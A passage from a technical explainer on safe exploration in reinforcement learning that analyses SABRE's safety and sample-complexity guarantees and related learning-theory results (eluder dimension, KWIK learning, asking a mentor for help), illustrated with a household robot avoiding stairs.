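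Bennett and colleagues deal with this by running one epoch for each step of an episode, so N = H. Their proof takes the steps in order, starting with the first state, which has the same distribution under every policy. Once the first epoch has settled nearly all of these first states, a certified policy can nearly always copy the first action of any safe policy. In the second epoch, certified policies can therefore reach the same second states as safe policies, and the agent can settle those too. After n epochs, the agent knows the safety of nearly every action available in the first n steps of any safe policy. Each epoch may leave a little uncertainty, but in the proof it adds at most 1/H of the total allowed for U(D) at the end.

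The prescribed number of epochs in the house would therefore be ten, but two were enough because the robot had certified all flat floor from the start.

The fixed policies also make it possible to bound the number of labels. All m episodes in a batch follow the same policy, so the m states they reach at any given step are independent draws from one distribution. A version of the halving argument for CAL then applies to each step separately.

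The proof requires the set of policies to stay fixed within an epoch, but the robot might do just as well if the set changed during the epoch. In the example, it could have crossed the 2 cm ledge as soon as it had the label. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a better analysis might justify a single loop that updates the set after every iteration.

### Certain safety, probable success

Under the assumptions, SABRE's agent takes no unsafe action in any run. Every action it takes is either certified as safe or chosen by the known safe policy, and certified verdicts are always right. This holds from the first episode, when there may be no labels, and also for the policy that SABRE returns.

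Near-optimality, by contrast, holds only with high probability, because two things can go wrong. The black-box algorithm has a small probability of failing, either when it looks for doubtful states or when it maximizes the real reward at the end. The m episodes in a batch can also be unrepresentative. If one in a hundred episodes leads past an unfamiliar doorway, a batch of 100 episodes has about a 37% chance of missing it. SABRE chooses the batch size and the black box's failure probabilities so that the total probability of failure is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is then within ε of the best safe one.

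When something goes wrong, the agent has too few certified actions or a poor policy for using them. In the house, it might stay in the study when it could be cleaning the living room, but it would not go down the stairs.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option SafeOpt tries is safe and it finds a nearly optimal one among those it can safely reach. This guarantee differs from SABRE's because the failure probability δ applies to safety as well. If the Gaussian process gives a range that is too high, SafeOpt can certify an option that hurts the patient. This risk remains because SafeOpt learns from noisy readings, and no finite number of them determines a value exactly. SABRE avoids the risk by assuming that the oracle makes no mistakes and that F contains f*, so its safety is certain only if both assumptions hold.

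## How many episodes and labels does SABRE need, and what did its test show?

SABRE's agent stays safe however briefly it trains, but it needs enough episodes and labels to learn a good policy. Bennett and colleagues bound both numbers in their Theorem 2. The bounds depend on the VC dimension d of the candidate class and on two other quantities, which describe where safe policies can take the agent and how hard it is to determine which actions are safe in the states they reach.

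### Covering the house with a few policies

The owner's labels for what the robot saw in the doorway are useful for every policy that passes through it. The number of batches of episodes needed to learn which actions are safe throughout the house therefore depends on how many different places the policies can lead to, which is measured by the policy-cover dimension, d_Π.

For a policy π and a set of states Z, let T(π, Z) be the average share of an episode that π spends in Z. Policies π₁, …, π_k cover a set of policies if, for every π in the set and every Z,

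T(π, Z) ≤ T(π₁, Z) + … + T(π_k, Z).

The policy-cover dimension is the smallest k that is always enough, whichever set of safe policies we want to cover.

In a finite environment, d_Π is at most the number of states. For each state, we can choose the policy in the set that spends the most time there. Any other policy's time in Z is the sum of its times in the states of Z, and in each of those states it spends no more time than the policy chosen for that state. Safe policies can reach five places in the invented house, so d_Π is at most 5 there.

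A robot with a camera never receives the same image twice, so it has infinitely many states. The bound still holds if a limited number of hidden states produce the images and no two hidden states can produce the same image. Such an environment is called a block MDP (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning). Bennett and colleagues show that d_Π in a block MDP is at most the number of hidden states.

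### One disagreement coefficient for every safe policy

The disagreement coefficient θ applies to one distribution of states, but SABRE's states have a different distribution for each policy and each step of the episode. Bennett and colleagues therefore define a coefficient for each combination of policy and step. Two candidates count as disagreeing about a state if they differ on at least one action. They assume that one finite number bounds these coefficients for every step and every safe policy, and θ stands for that number in this section.

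The SABRE paper gives linear boundaries with bounded density as a case its assumption covers. But the known result, as Wiener and colleagues report it, also requires the true boundary to cross the area where the states lie. That may not hold, because many safe policies stay well away from the boundary.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows the problem. Suppose the robot follows the fallback policy, "don't move", and its starting positions are spread evenly over a round patch of floor far from the stairs. Each candidate is a straight line on the floor plan, and some candidates wrongly cut off a thin slice at the edge of the patch. Slices that each hold 0.1% of the positions together cover about 2.8%, or 28 times as much as one slice. For slices that each hold one position in a million, the ratio is about 280. It grows without limit as the slices shrink, so θ is infinite even for the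 fallback policy.

The paper's appendix has a weaker assumption for such cases, which lets the coefficient θ(r) grow as the permitted error r shrinks, as long as r · θ(r) tends to zero. The round patch meets this condition, but the bound on the number of labels then grows as a power of 1/ε instead of logarithmically. The corridor with a possible hole fails even the weaker condition. If a safe policy visits a continuous stretch that has no hole, a tiny hole anywhere in it would still seem possible, so θ(r) = 1/r and r · θ(r) stays at 1. The robot would still be safe in that corridor, but Theorem 2 would not guarantee how good its final policy is.

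### What the theorem says

Let A be the number of actions and n(ε) the number of episodes that the black-box learner needs to reach accuracy ε. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, SABRE returns a policy within ε of the best safe one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

H⁴ · d_Π · θ² · d · log(1/δ) / ε + H · d_Π · n(ε/H²) episodes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of labels is at most

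A · H² · d_Π · θ² · d · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ).

The first term for episodes covers collecting doubtful states, and the second covers repeated runs of the black-box learner. Doubling the episode length multiplies the first term by 16 and the number of labels by 4. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the first term by 10, but log(1/ε) by only 1.5.

The second term is often the larger one. For an environment with S states, Bennett and colleagues use UCB-VI, a learner with strong guarantees for finite environments. UCB-VI alone needs on the order of H³ · S · A/ε² episodes, and SABRE needs H⁸ · S² · A · θ² · d/ε² in total. Most of the extra powers of H arise because SABRE must find its exploration policies to within ε/(8H²), a much tighter tolerance than the final policy needs.

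### A batch of labels halves one policy's doubt

As before, a state is doubtful if at least one of its actions is in the disagreement region. Call the average share of an episode that a policy spends in doubtful states its doubt. The proof sets a target for this share,

Δ = ε/(4H³),

and begins by showing that one batch of m episodes halves the doubt of the policy that the agent follows, unless the doubt is already below Δ/2.

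Suppose that at one step of the episode, the policy is in a doubtful state with probability p. We call a candidate bad if it differs from f* at that step with probability greater than p/(4θ), which means it is wrong about at least a fraction 1/(4θ) of the doubtful states. If the owner labels k doubtful states and the labels contradict every bad candidate, then by the definition of θ, the probability that the surviving candidates disagree at that step is at most p/4. The halving argument for CAL uses the same reasoning with a bound of p/2.

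The proof reduces p to a quarter where it can, because it cannot guarantee a reduction at every step. If p is below Δ/8 at some step, the batch may contain no doubtful state from that step. Such steps contribute at most Δ/8 to the average, which is at most a quarter of the policy's doubt. At the other steps, p falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the two groups of steps together contribute at most half of the policy's previous doubt.

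The VC dimension enters the proof only here, in the choice of k. The k labels have to contradict all bad candidates, and there may be infinitely many. The proof compares two numbers for each candidate: the share of the k labelled states on which it agrees with f*, and the probability that it agrees on a random doubtful state. If d is finite, the expected value of the largest gap between the two, over all candidates, is at most C · √(d/k) for some constant C. Bennett and colleagues make the gap small enough by choosing

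k = 50θ² · (2C²d + ln(2H/δ')),

where δ' is the permitted probability that the batch fails. If d were infinite, this formula would give no finite k.

The agent then has to wait until it has met k doubtful states at each step that matters. At some of those steps, it meets a doubtful state in only a fraction Δ/8 of episodes, so a batch needs at least 8k/Δ episodes.

### Enough batches settle every policy in the set

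SABRE keeps its set of certified policies fixed during an epoch. Halving one policy's doubt may barely reduce the doubt of another that visits different states, and the cover dimension accounts for this.

Let M be the largest doubt of any policy in the set. The d_Π policies that cover the set then have a total doubt of at most d_Π · M. As long as some policy has a doubt above both M/2 and Δ, the black-box learner finds one with a doubt of at least M/4, and the next batch removes at least half of that doubt, which is at least M/8. By the definition of a cover, the total doubt of the covering policies also falls by at least M/8. The total would reach zero after at most 8d_Π such batches, so by then the largest doubt must have fallen to M/2 or to Δ.

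Repeating this brings the largest doubt down to Δ after

B = 8 · d_Π · log₂(4H³/ε)

batches, with the logarithm rounded up. (The paper prints H³/(4ε) inside the logarithm, but its own lemma gives 4H³/ε.)

### H epochs reach the policies outside the set

The step-by-step induction described earlier extends this bound to all safe policies, including those the agent cannot certify yet.

Suppose that after n − 1 epochs, every safe policy is unlikely to meet a doubtful state in its first n − 1 steps. Take any safe policy and, as in the proof of Lemma 1, make a copy that uses the fallback in doubtful states. The copy belongs to the set that epoch n works on, and it behaves exactly like the original until the original meets a doubtful state. So if the original is in a doubtful state at step n, either it met one earlier, which is unlikely by assumption, or the copy is in one too. The second case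 has probability at most H · Δ, because epoch n has brought the copy's average doubt over H steps down to Δ.

The proof allows each epoch twice this amount, or ε/(2H²). Over H epochs that adds up to ε/(2H), the limit on U(D) that Lemma 1 requires.

The H³ in Δ comes from three separate factors of H. The first is there because a single doubtful state can make the agent lose a whole episode's reward, the second because the allowance is divided among H epochs, and the third because doubt is averaged over H steps. With H = 5 and ε = 0.1, Δ is 0.0002, so the agent has to keep exploring until its policies are in doubtful states for at most one step in 5,000.

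### Why labels cost so much less than episodes

A rare doubtful state takes many episodes to find but at most A labels to resolve, so the bound on episodes contains 1/ε, while the bound on labels contains only log(1/ε).

Within a batch, each group of k doubtful states at a given step cuts p by a factor of four. After about log m such groups, the remaining episodes in the batch are unlikely to meet another doubtful state at that step. A batch therefore uses on the order of A · H · k · log m labels, and there are H · B batches. Multiplying these gives the bound in the theorem. Both B and log m contain log(1/ε), so the number of labels grows with the square of log(1/ε), although the theorem's notation hides one of the two factors.

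### Two steps in the proof that could be better

The next two points are the author's own analysis, not published results. They concern the choice of k.

The factor θ² arises because the proof compares observed and true rates of agreement for all candidates using a general bound that ignores how rare mistakes are. The agent only needs to catch a bad candidate making one mistake, which takes far fewer labels than estimating how often it is wrong. A candidate that is wrong about 1% of states has a 95% chance of being caught within 300 labels, while a bound of the general kind requires about 15,000 labels to estimate its error rate to within one percentage point. The argument by Blumer and colleagues for candidates that fit all the labels relies on catching a single mistake, so it requires on the order of θ log θ labels instead of θ².

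That argument does not apply directly, because each state has several actions and a candidate is kept after a labelled state only if it is right about every action there. Bennett and colleagues replace this condition with being right about one randomly chosen action, since a candidate that is right about every action is also right about that one. But the quantity they bound multiplies each term by a random plus or minus sign, and that comparison no longer holds when signs can be negative.

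A small example shows what goes wrong. There are two states and three actions, and f* labels everything safe. The class has three other candidates:

- one forbids only action 1 in state 1;
- one forbids only action 2 in state 2;
- one forbids only action 3, but in both states.

No two candidates forbid the same state-action pair, so the class cannot shatter two pairs and has VC dimension 1. Depending on the candidate, the states where it is wrong about some action are neither state, state 1 only, state 2 only, or both, which covers every possible pattern on two states. The same construction with n states and 2ⁿ − 1 actions produces every pattern on n states and still has VC dimension 1. The VC dimension d alone therefore does not limit the number of patterns, and the bound must also depend on the number of actions.

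Sauer's lemma repairs the step. The labels a candidate gives to all the pairs determine the states in which it is wrong, and k states with A actions make kA pairs. Candidates can therefore produce at most (ekA/d)^d patterns on k states. If we put this count into the argument by Blumer and colleagues, with a permitted error of 1/(4θ), the chance that a bad candidate survives is at most

2 · (2ekA/d)^d · 2^(−k/(8θ)).

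A k on the order of θ · (d log(θA) + log(1/δ')) is enough. This grows only logarithmically with the number of actions A. The θ² in Theorem 2 becomes θ, up to logarithmic factors, in the label bound and in the first term of the episode bound.

For d = 10, θ = 10 and a failure probability of one in a million at each step, this gives about 11,800 doubtful states for a single action and 13,500 for four. The paper's formula gives at least 69,000, even without the term that contains d. At θ = 100 with four actions, this calculation gives about 164,000 and the paper's formula gives about 6.9 million.

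### The test

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a simulated block MDP with 4 actions, 5-step episodes and 21 hidden states. The hidden states consist of a starting state and four paths of five states each.

| Path | Reward | What it offers the learner |
|---|---|---|
| High-reward | 0.2 per step, 2 at the last step | labels reveal the safety function slowly |
| Low-reward | −1 per step | labels reveal it quickly |
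| Safe | 0 | the known safe action leads here, and the agent stays |
| Unsafe | −1 per step | unsafe actions lead here |

The best possible return is 2.8, which the agent gets by staying on the high-reward path throughout. For every action the agent also receives a list of numbers, called safety features, which represent something like the readings of a distance sensor. The true safety function and all the candidates are linear in these features. All the features vary on the low-reward path, so labels there are more informative. An agent that only pursues reward would therefore learn about safety slowly.

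The black-box learner was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm that often works well but has no proven limit on the number of episodes it needs. PPO without safety restrictions was also the baseline. Each method ran for 7,000 episodes, and the whole test was repeated five times. SABRE used 5,500 of its episodes to explore, 1,000 to maximize the real reward and 500 to run the final policy. Exploration had five epochs of one batch each. In each batch, PPO trained for 1,000 episodes and the resulting policy then ran for 100.

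SABRE took no unsafe action in any run, while PPO took many. Both finished with a similar, nearly optimal return. SABRE's return was negative while it explored because, by design, it used the low-reward path to learn about safety. It queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met.

If every observed state counts once for each action, 7,000 episodes contain 140,000 pairs, and 0.2% of them is about 280 labels. This percentage makes SABRE look more efficient than it is, because SABRE asks only about states from its batches, which made up 500 of the 7,000 episodes and contained 10,000 pairs. SABRE needs about 97% fewer labels than labeling every pair in those batches would. Running the final policy for longer would lower the 0.2% without reducing the number of labels the owner has to give.

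SABRE took no unsafe actions in the simulation, but this was guaranteed unless the code had errors, because the simulation was built to meet SABRE's safety assumptions. The result confirms that the implementation works, but doesn't show how often those assumptions hold outside a simulation.

A high return is also limited evidence that an agent has learned about safety, because unsafe actions lead to a path with a reward of −1 per step, and an agent that cares only about reward learns to avoid them too. The best policy overall is therefore also the best safe policy, and PPO could reach a similar return without any notion of safety. The test leaves out a conflict found in many real tasks, where an unsafe action, such as taking a shortcut over an electrical cord, earns more reward. SABRE also allows for actions with random effects, but the hidden states in this test changed deterministically,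 so the only randomness was in the observations and the agent's choices.

The naive method from the previous section, which pursues reward and asks about doubtful states along the way, also did very well. Bennett and colleagues had it label states as often as SABRE did, and SABRE needed fewer rounds of labelling to learn the safety function and reached a nearly optimal policy sooner. Exploring for its own sake should help most in an environment like this one, where a path with low reward provides useful information about safety. SABRE's lead was small even here, which suggests that the naive method may be good enough in many environments.

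### How far the test was from the theorem

The test used far fewer episodes than Theorem 2 asks for. The table compares the two for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| | Enough for the theorem | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 5 | 5 |
| Batches per epoch | up to 2,184 | 1 |
| Episodes per batch | at least 86 million | 100 |

The number of batches is 8 × 21 × 13, where 21 is the number of hidden states and 13 is log₂(5,000) rounded up. Safe policies never reach the five unsafe states, so a cover of 16 policies is enough, which reduces the number of batches to 1,664. The number of episodes per batch comes from the explicit formula in the paper's appendix, with θ set to 1 and the part containing d left out. Neither row includes the black-box learner. With HOMER, a learner with a proven bound for block MDPs, the paper's total is about 4 × 10²² episodes before constants, logarithms, θ and d.

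These figures are sufficient, but nobody has shown that SABRE needs numbers close to them. The test environment is also much easier than the worst case. Its hidden states follow one another deterministically, so a policy that heads for a doubtful state reaches it nearly every time, and the agent doesn't need thousands of episodes to get there. This is probably also why five epochs were enough, since each can take the agent at least one step further along the paths.

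The test therefore supports the algorithm more than the theorem. PPO does not meet the theorem's requirements for a black-box learner, and Bennett and colleagues updated the disagreement region after each label instead of after each batch. The safety guarantee still holds with both changes, because the agent takes only certified actions, but the reward guarantee no longer applies. The test also cannot confirm the theorem's most useful claim, that the number of labels grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. That claim is about how the numbers change with the problem, and the test used a single environment with one episode length.

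### Later work

*Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* tests a rival algorithm somewhat more broadly, on 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 squares where the agent moves in the intended direction only 80% of the time. The algorithm took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only whether its next action was safe earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. The test did not include SABRE, so it does not show which of the two algorithms is better.

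*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) says both algorithms explore random environments with few or no unsafe actions, but criticizes them for needing a known safe policy and a source of true labels for the states they visit.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more recent bound for a different problem, in which the agent never observes its reward and learns about both reward and safety from people's binary judgements. Every policy it follows must satisfy the safety constraints, but these limit expected totals, not individual actions. The leading term in the bound on the number of human judgements is 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies that term by 256. SABRE's bound contains log(1/ε), which increases only by a constant when ε is halved, but the bound holds only for realizable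 problems.

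## What if the states do not come from a fixed distribution?

CAL asks few questions only if the states arrive in a favourable order. Suppose the robot's corridor is 10 metres long and has 10,000 positions, 1 mm apart. If they arrive in random order, CAL asks about 19 of them on average. Suppose instead that the robot starts at the far wall and drives towards the stairs, and that moving forward is safe for the first 7 metres. Until CAL sees an "unsafe" label, the threshold may lie just behind the robot or anywhere ahead of it, so each new position is in the disagreement region and CAL asks about it. The 7,001st question returns the first "unsafe" label, which determines the labels of all the remaining positions.

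The candidates are still thresholds, with VC dimension 1. The earlier counting argument fails because it relied on each position being equally likely to have arrived last, which meant that a new position was rarely the furthest safe one so far. Here, each new position is the furthest safe one so far until the robot reaches the limit.

A cautious robot produces this bad order without anyone arranging it, because it moves forward only from certified positions and each "safe" label certifies nothing beyond the robot's current position.

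An opponent who picks the states can make CAL ask about all 10,000 positions by alternating between the lowest and the highest position still in doubt. If positions are real numbers, the opponent can keep CAL asking forever by always picking a new position between the highest one labelled safe and the lowest one labelled unsafe.

SABRE avoids this problem by following one policy for a whole batch of episodes, so that the states it visits at a given step are independent draws. A learner that must handle each state as it arrives cannot do this, and its guarantees depend on stricter measures than the VC dimension.

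### Counting mistakes and counting questions

In the standard model of online learning, the learner guesses the label of each state and then sees the true label. The Littlestone dimension measures how many wrong guesses an opponent can force. It is defined using mistake trees. A mistake tree is a full binary tree with a state at each branching point and one branch for each label, "safe" or "unsafe". A candidate class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some candidate gives exactly the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no deepest one. An opponent can force one mistake at each level of such a tree by walking down it and always taking the branch that contradicts the learner's guess.

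For thresholds on a continuous corridor, a tree of positions can have 0.5 at the root, 0.75 after "safe" and 0.25 after "unsafe", and continue halving the remaining interval. Each path, however long, fits some threshold, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With only 1,000 positions, there are 1,001 thresholds. That is enough for a halving tree of depth 9, but not for a tree of depth 10, whose 1,024 paths each need a different threshold, so the dimension is 9. A learner that always guesses with the majority of the thresholds that fit the labels so far makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them.

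Nine mistakes in 1,000 would be excellent for a spam filter, but a robot falls down the stairs each time it wrongly guesses "safe".

For a learner that never guesses, the relevant measure is the eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) studies a version for yes-no labels. For a true function f*, it is the largest m for which there are states x₁, …, x_m and candidates f₁, …, f_m such that each fᵢ differs from f* at xᵢ but agrees with f* at all earlier states x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁. The eluder dimension of the class is the largest such m over all f* in the class. The star number has the same definition except that fᵢ must also agree with f* at the later states.

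The states that CAL queries meet this definition, because whenever CAL queries xᵢ, some candidate differs from f* there but agrees with f* on every earlier query. Conversely, if states that meet the definition arrive in order, each one is in the disagreement region when it arrives, so CAL queries it. The eluder dimension is therefore the largest number of queries CAL can make, whatever order the states arrive in. A learner that must be certain of its answers cannot make fewer queries on the worst sequence, since any answer it guesses inside the disagreement region could be wrong.

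| Measure | Thresholds on 1,000 positions | Thresholds on a continuous corridor | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1 | 1 | labels needed when states are random |
| Star number | 2 | 2 | the disagreement coefficient, over all distributions |
| Littlestone dimension | 9 | infinite | mistakes by a learner that always guesses |
| Eluder dimension | 1,000 | infinite | questions from a learner that never guesses |

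The definition of the eluder dimension leaves open how fᵢ labels the states after xᵢ, and there are two extremes. If every fᵢ agrees with f* at all later states, the sequence has the star pattern, like the small hole that could be anywhere in the corridor. If every fᵢ differs from f* at all later states, it has the pattern of the robot approaching the stairs, and the length of the longest such sequence is the threshold dimension. Li and colleagues prove that if neither the star number nor the threshold dimension exceeds k, the eluder dimension is at most 4^k, so it can be infinite only if one of the other two is. They colour each pair of states in the sequence red or blue, according to whether the earlier state's candidate agrees with f* at the later state. By Ramsey's theorem, a long enough sequence contains many states whose pairs all have the same colour, and these states form one of the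 two patterns.

The threshold dimension is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. An online learner therefore needs only one of the two conditions if it guesses, but needs both if it refuses to guess. Linear boundaries do not meet either condition.

Numeric feedback again makes the problem much easier. For real-valued linear functions of n features, the eluder dimension is on the order of n · log(R/ε), where R limits the size of the coefficients and ε is the permitted error. (For real values the definition asks only for near agreement on the earlier states.)

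Any finite class has an eluder dimension of at most |F| − 1. If a designer kept only 100 thresholds, 10 cm apart, the learner would ask at most 99 questions, whatever order the states arrived in. But the certified verdicts would be reliable only if the true threshold was one of the 100.

### Admitting ignorance

Whether a learner may guess depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *learning with catastrophes*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He argues that traditional machine learning typically cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions.

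*Reliable prediction*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, argues that most settings in learning theory give bounds too weak for high-stakes use, because new data do not always look like the training data and a single wrong prediction can be catastrophic. When the stakes are this high, a predictor should either be reliable or indicate when it might not be, so that a person can answer instead.

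The article describes KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a framework that makes this demand precise. The learner receives an arbitrary sequence of questions and either answers each one or says that it does not know. Every answer must be within ε of a good one. After each "don't know", the learner receives the true answer. Suppose the learner consults 100 experts, one of whom predicts well. It answers when all the experts with a good record so far agree to within ε. Otherwise it says that it does not know, and marks down the experts who turn out to be wrong.

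With noiseless safety labels, a KWIK learner can use CAL's rule, treating the candidates as its experts. With 100 candidates, it answers "don't know" at most 99 times. For thresholds on 1,000 positions, it may do so 1,000 times, whereas the guessing learner made nine mistakes. Arbital notes that it is hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. The eluder dimension explains much of this difficulty for yes-or-no answers, because it is infinite for many ordinary classes.

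### Copying an expert without guessing

*Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* (Hanneke, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same requirement to an agent that acts. Apprenticeship learning means learning a task by copying an expert. The agent does not know its environment or the optimal policy, but it knows a class of policies that contains the optimal one. In any state, it can ask the expert for the optimal action. The agent is reliable if every action it takes without asking is guaranteed to be optimal. Hanneke and colleagues give a reliable algorithm that asks the smallest possible number of questions, and they prove that the eluder dimension of the policy class determines this number.

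The result has a short explanation when there are two actions and the expert makes no mistakes. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the eluder dimension of a policy class by replacing safety functions with policies. The agent can keep every policy that fits the expert's answers so far, act when they all choose the same action, and ask otherwise. Its questions form a sequence of the kind in the definition, so the number of questions is at most the eluder dimension.

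The lower bound comes from an environment that leads the agent through the states x₁, …, x_m whatever it does. When the agent reaches xᵢ, the true policy and fᵢ both fit all the answers it could have collected, but they choose different actions. If the agent acted without asking, it would be wrong under one of them. A reliable agent therefore has to ask m times.

Under this theorem, the learner always flags what it does not know, with no assumption about how states arise. But there is no limit on the number of questions it may ask, even for a policy class as simple as "drive forward up to some threshold, then turn back". The expert also has a harder job than SABRE's owner, who judges after an episode whether an action would have been safe. This expert has to know the best action and give it before the agent can move on.

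### Between random and arbitrary order

Most states a robot meets fall somewhere between independent draws from one distribution and choices made by an opponent. Two results from 2025 cover some of these intermediate cases.

Suppose the robot will work in k rooms, each with its own distribution of states, and the owner wants a low error rate in every room. The learner can draw unlabelled states from any room and choose which to have labelled. Treating the whole house as one distribution and aiming for an average error of ε/k would keep the error in each room to at most ε, but *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* proves that the disagreement coefficient of the average distribution can be k times θ_max, the largest coefficient of any single room.

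Its own algorithm needs, in the realizable case and up to logarithmic factors,

θ_max · (d + k) · ln(1/ε) labels,

where earlier work had k · d in place of d + k. For 50 rooms and VC dimension 10, this replaces a factor of 500 with one of 60. The paper also proves a matching lower bound.

The algorithm shrinks a version space in rounds, as CAL does, and each round builds on an earlier passive method for several distributions. That method looks for a rule with a low average error over the rooms. Such a rule must do well in a good share of them, so the learner can check each room, set aside those where the rule is good enough, and repeat for the rest. The learner therefore needs the labelled examples for learning a rule, whose number depends on d, once per repetition instead of once per room.

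SABRE's label bound multiplies the policy-cover dimension by d, much as the older bounds multiplied k by d, so a similar improvement might be possible. But SABRE's agent cannot draw states from each distribution at will, because it first has to find policies that produce those states. The theorem for several rooms also does not meet Christiano's standard, because it limits only the error rate, and only in the rooms on the list.

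**Inserted states.** *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies a stream of random states into which an adversary may insert any number of states it chooses. All the labels are correct, but the learner never finds out which states the adversary inserted. The learner may answer or abstain. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the state was random.

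The counting argument for CAL still applies to a learner that abstains exactly in the disagreement region. Inserted states carry correct labels, so they can only shrink the region. The adversary must decide whether to insert a state before seeing the next random one, so the random states that reach the learner are still independent draws. In the corridor, the n-th of them falls in the remaining gap with probability at most 2/n, as before. The learner therefore abstains on about 19 of 10,000 random positions, however many others the adversary adds, and it never gives a wrong answer.

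For some classes the disagreement region stays large even without an adversary, as in the two-arc example. Heinzler presents and corrects 2023 results by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty that cover all classes of finite VC dimension, provided the learner knows the distribution of the random states. Their method also considers how likely the surviving candidates are to shatter several random states together, while CAL considers one state at a time. The guarantee limits the sum of wrong answers and counted abstentions, so the learner may make some mistakes. A designer who cannot accept even one mistake has to keep using the disagreement region.

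The scoring also favors the learner by not penalizing abstentions on unfamiliar scenes. If guests keep moving the furniture, the owner has to answer questions about the resulting scenes too.

### Accepting mistakes that cost little

A learner can ask far fewer questions if some of its mistakes are nearly harmless. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that acts for T steps and can ask a mentor for help at any of them. If it asks, it sees and takes the mentor's action. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent never observes the payoffs.

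The learner's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's own. The goal is for both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the learner asks a question to approach zero as T grows.

The main assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar states. If μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in state x and π is the mentor's policy, then for some number L and all states x and x',

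|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x'))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x').

So if the agent copies what the mentor did in a state at distance 0.01, the risk rises by at most 0.01 · L.

Even so, they prove that the goal is impossible in general. Suppose a corridor of length 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at its edges, for an average of 1 in 40,000. If the agent acts at a million random positions and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always avoids it. In the proof, the number of sections grows with T, faster than the number of questions but slower than T itself,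 so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe tends to zero.

The mentor's policy in this example could be any of 2^10,000 policies, and the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. The goal becomes achievable if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the states are σ-smooth. Under σ-smoothness, an opponent still picks the distribution from which each state is drawn, but no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, the opponent can confine the robot to any 10 cm of a 10-metre corridor but cannot place it at an exact position.

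The algorithm first replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives them equal weights. In the smooth case the list has at most (41/ε)^d members, where ε is the accuracy of the approximation. At each step the agent does the following:

1. With a small probability p, ask the mentor, and lower the weight of every policy on the list that would have chosen a different action.
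2. Otherwise, draw a policy from the list in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. If the record contains a state within distance ε^(1/n) where the mentor chose that action, take it. Here n is the number of coordinates that describe a state.
4. If not, ask the mentor and add the answer to the record.

The weights come from Hedge, a standard online learning method, and keep the number of mistakes small. The record limits the risk from each mistake, because the agent only takes actions that the mentor has taken in a nearby state. For one coordinate and a million steps, the prescribed values are ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.1. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the factors d, L and σ, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is about 1%. It asks roughly 100,000 questions.

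In general, with the same factors left out, the regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with a question is at most on the order of T^(−1/(4n+2)). These bounds weaken quickly as the number of state coordinates, n, grows. With ten coordinates and a million steps, they allow a regret of about 50% and questions at 72% of steps. The bound on the share of questions drops to a tenth only after 10^42 steps. The bounds therefore guarantee very little for a robot with a camera, although they are upper limits and the algorithm may do better in practice.

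Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so this theorem does not cover them when states arrive in arbitrary order. Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm that handles this case for states on a line. It divides the corridor into short stretches, asks once in each and reuses the answer throughout that stretch. When it has used a stretch many times, it splits the stretch in half and asks again. Mistakes happen only in stretches that contain the true threshold, and the loss from each mistake is at most L times the length of the stretch. For a million steps in a corridor of length 1 with L = 1, one setting gives at most about 158,000 questions and a regret of at most 0.4%, whatever order the states arrive in. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension allows something similar.

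How useful these results are for safety depends on whether local generalization holds. It fails at the top of the stairs if a state is just a position. Copying "forward" from 1 mm before the limit to 1 mm beyond it turns a safe move into a certain fall, so L would have to be at least 500 per metre. If positions are continuous, no finite L is enough. Plaut and colleagues reply that a state can be any description of the agent's situation. A description that includes the reading from a downward-facing sensor might put the two positions far apart. The algorithm needs only a way to measure distance and does not need to know L, but someone still has to find a description for which local generalization holds.

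Without local generalization, the agent again faces the problem of the hole in the corridor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policies are intervals (VC dimension 2) and positions are uniform and independent, any agent whose share of questions tends to zero has regret that tends to 1 in the worst case. For example, if the hole could be in any of 10,000 places and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, it has at least a 90% chance of never asking about the hole, although it reaches the hole about 100 times.

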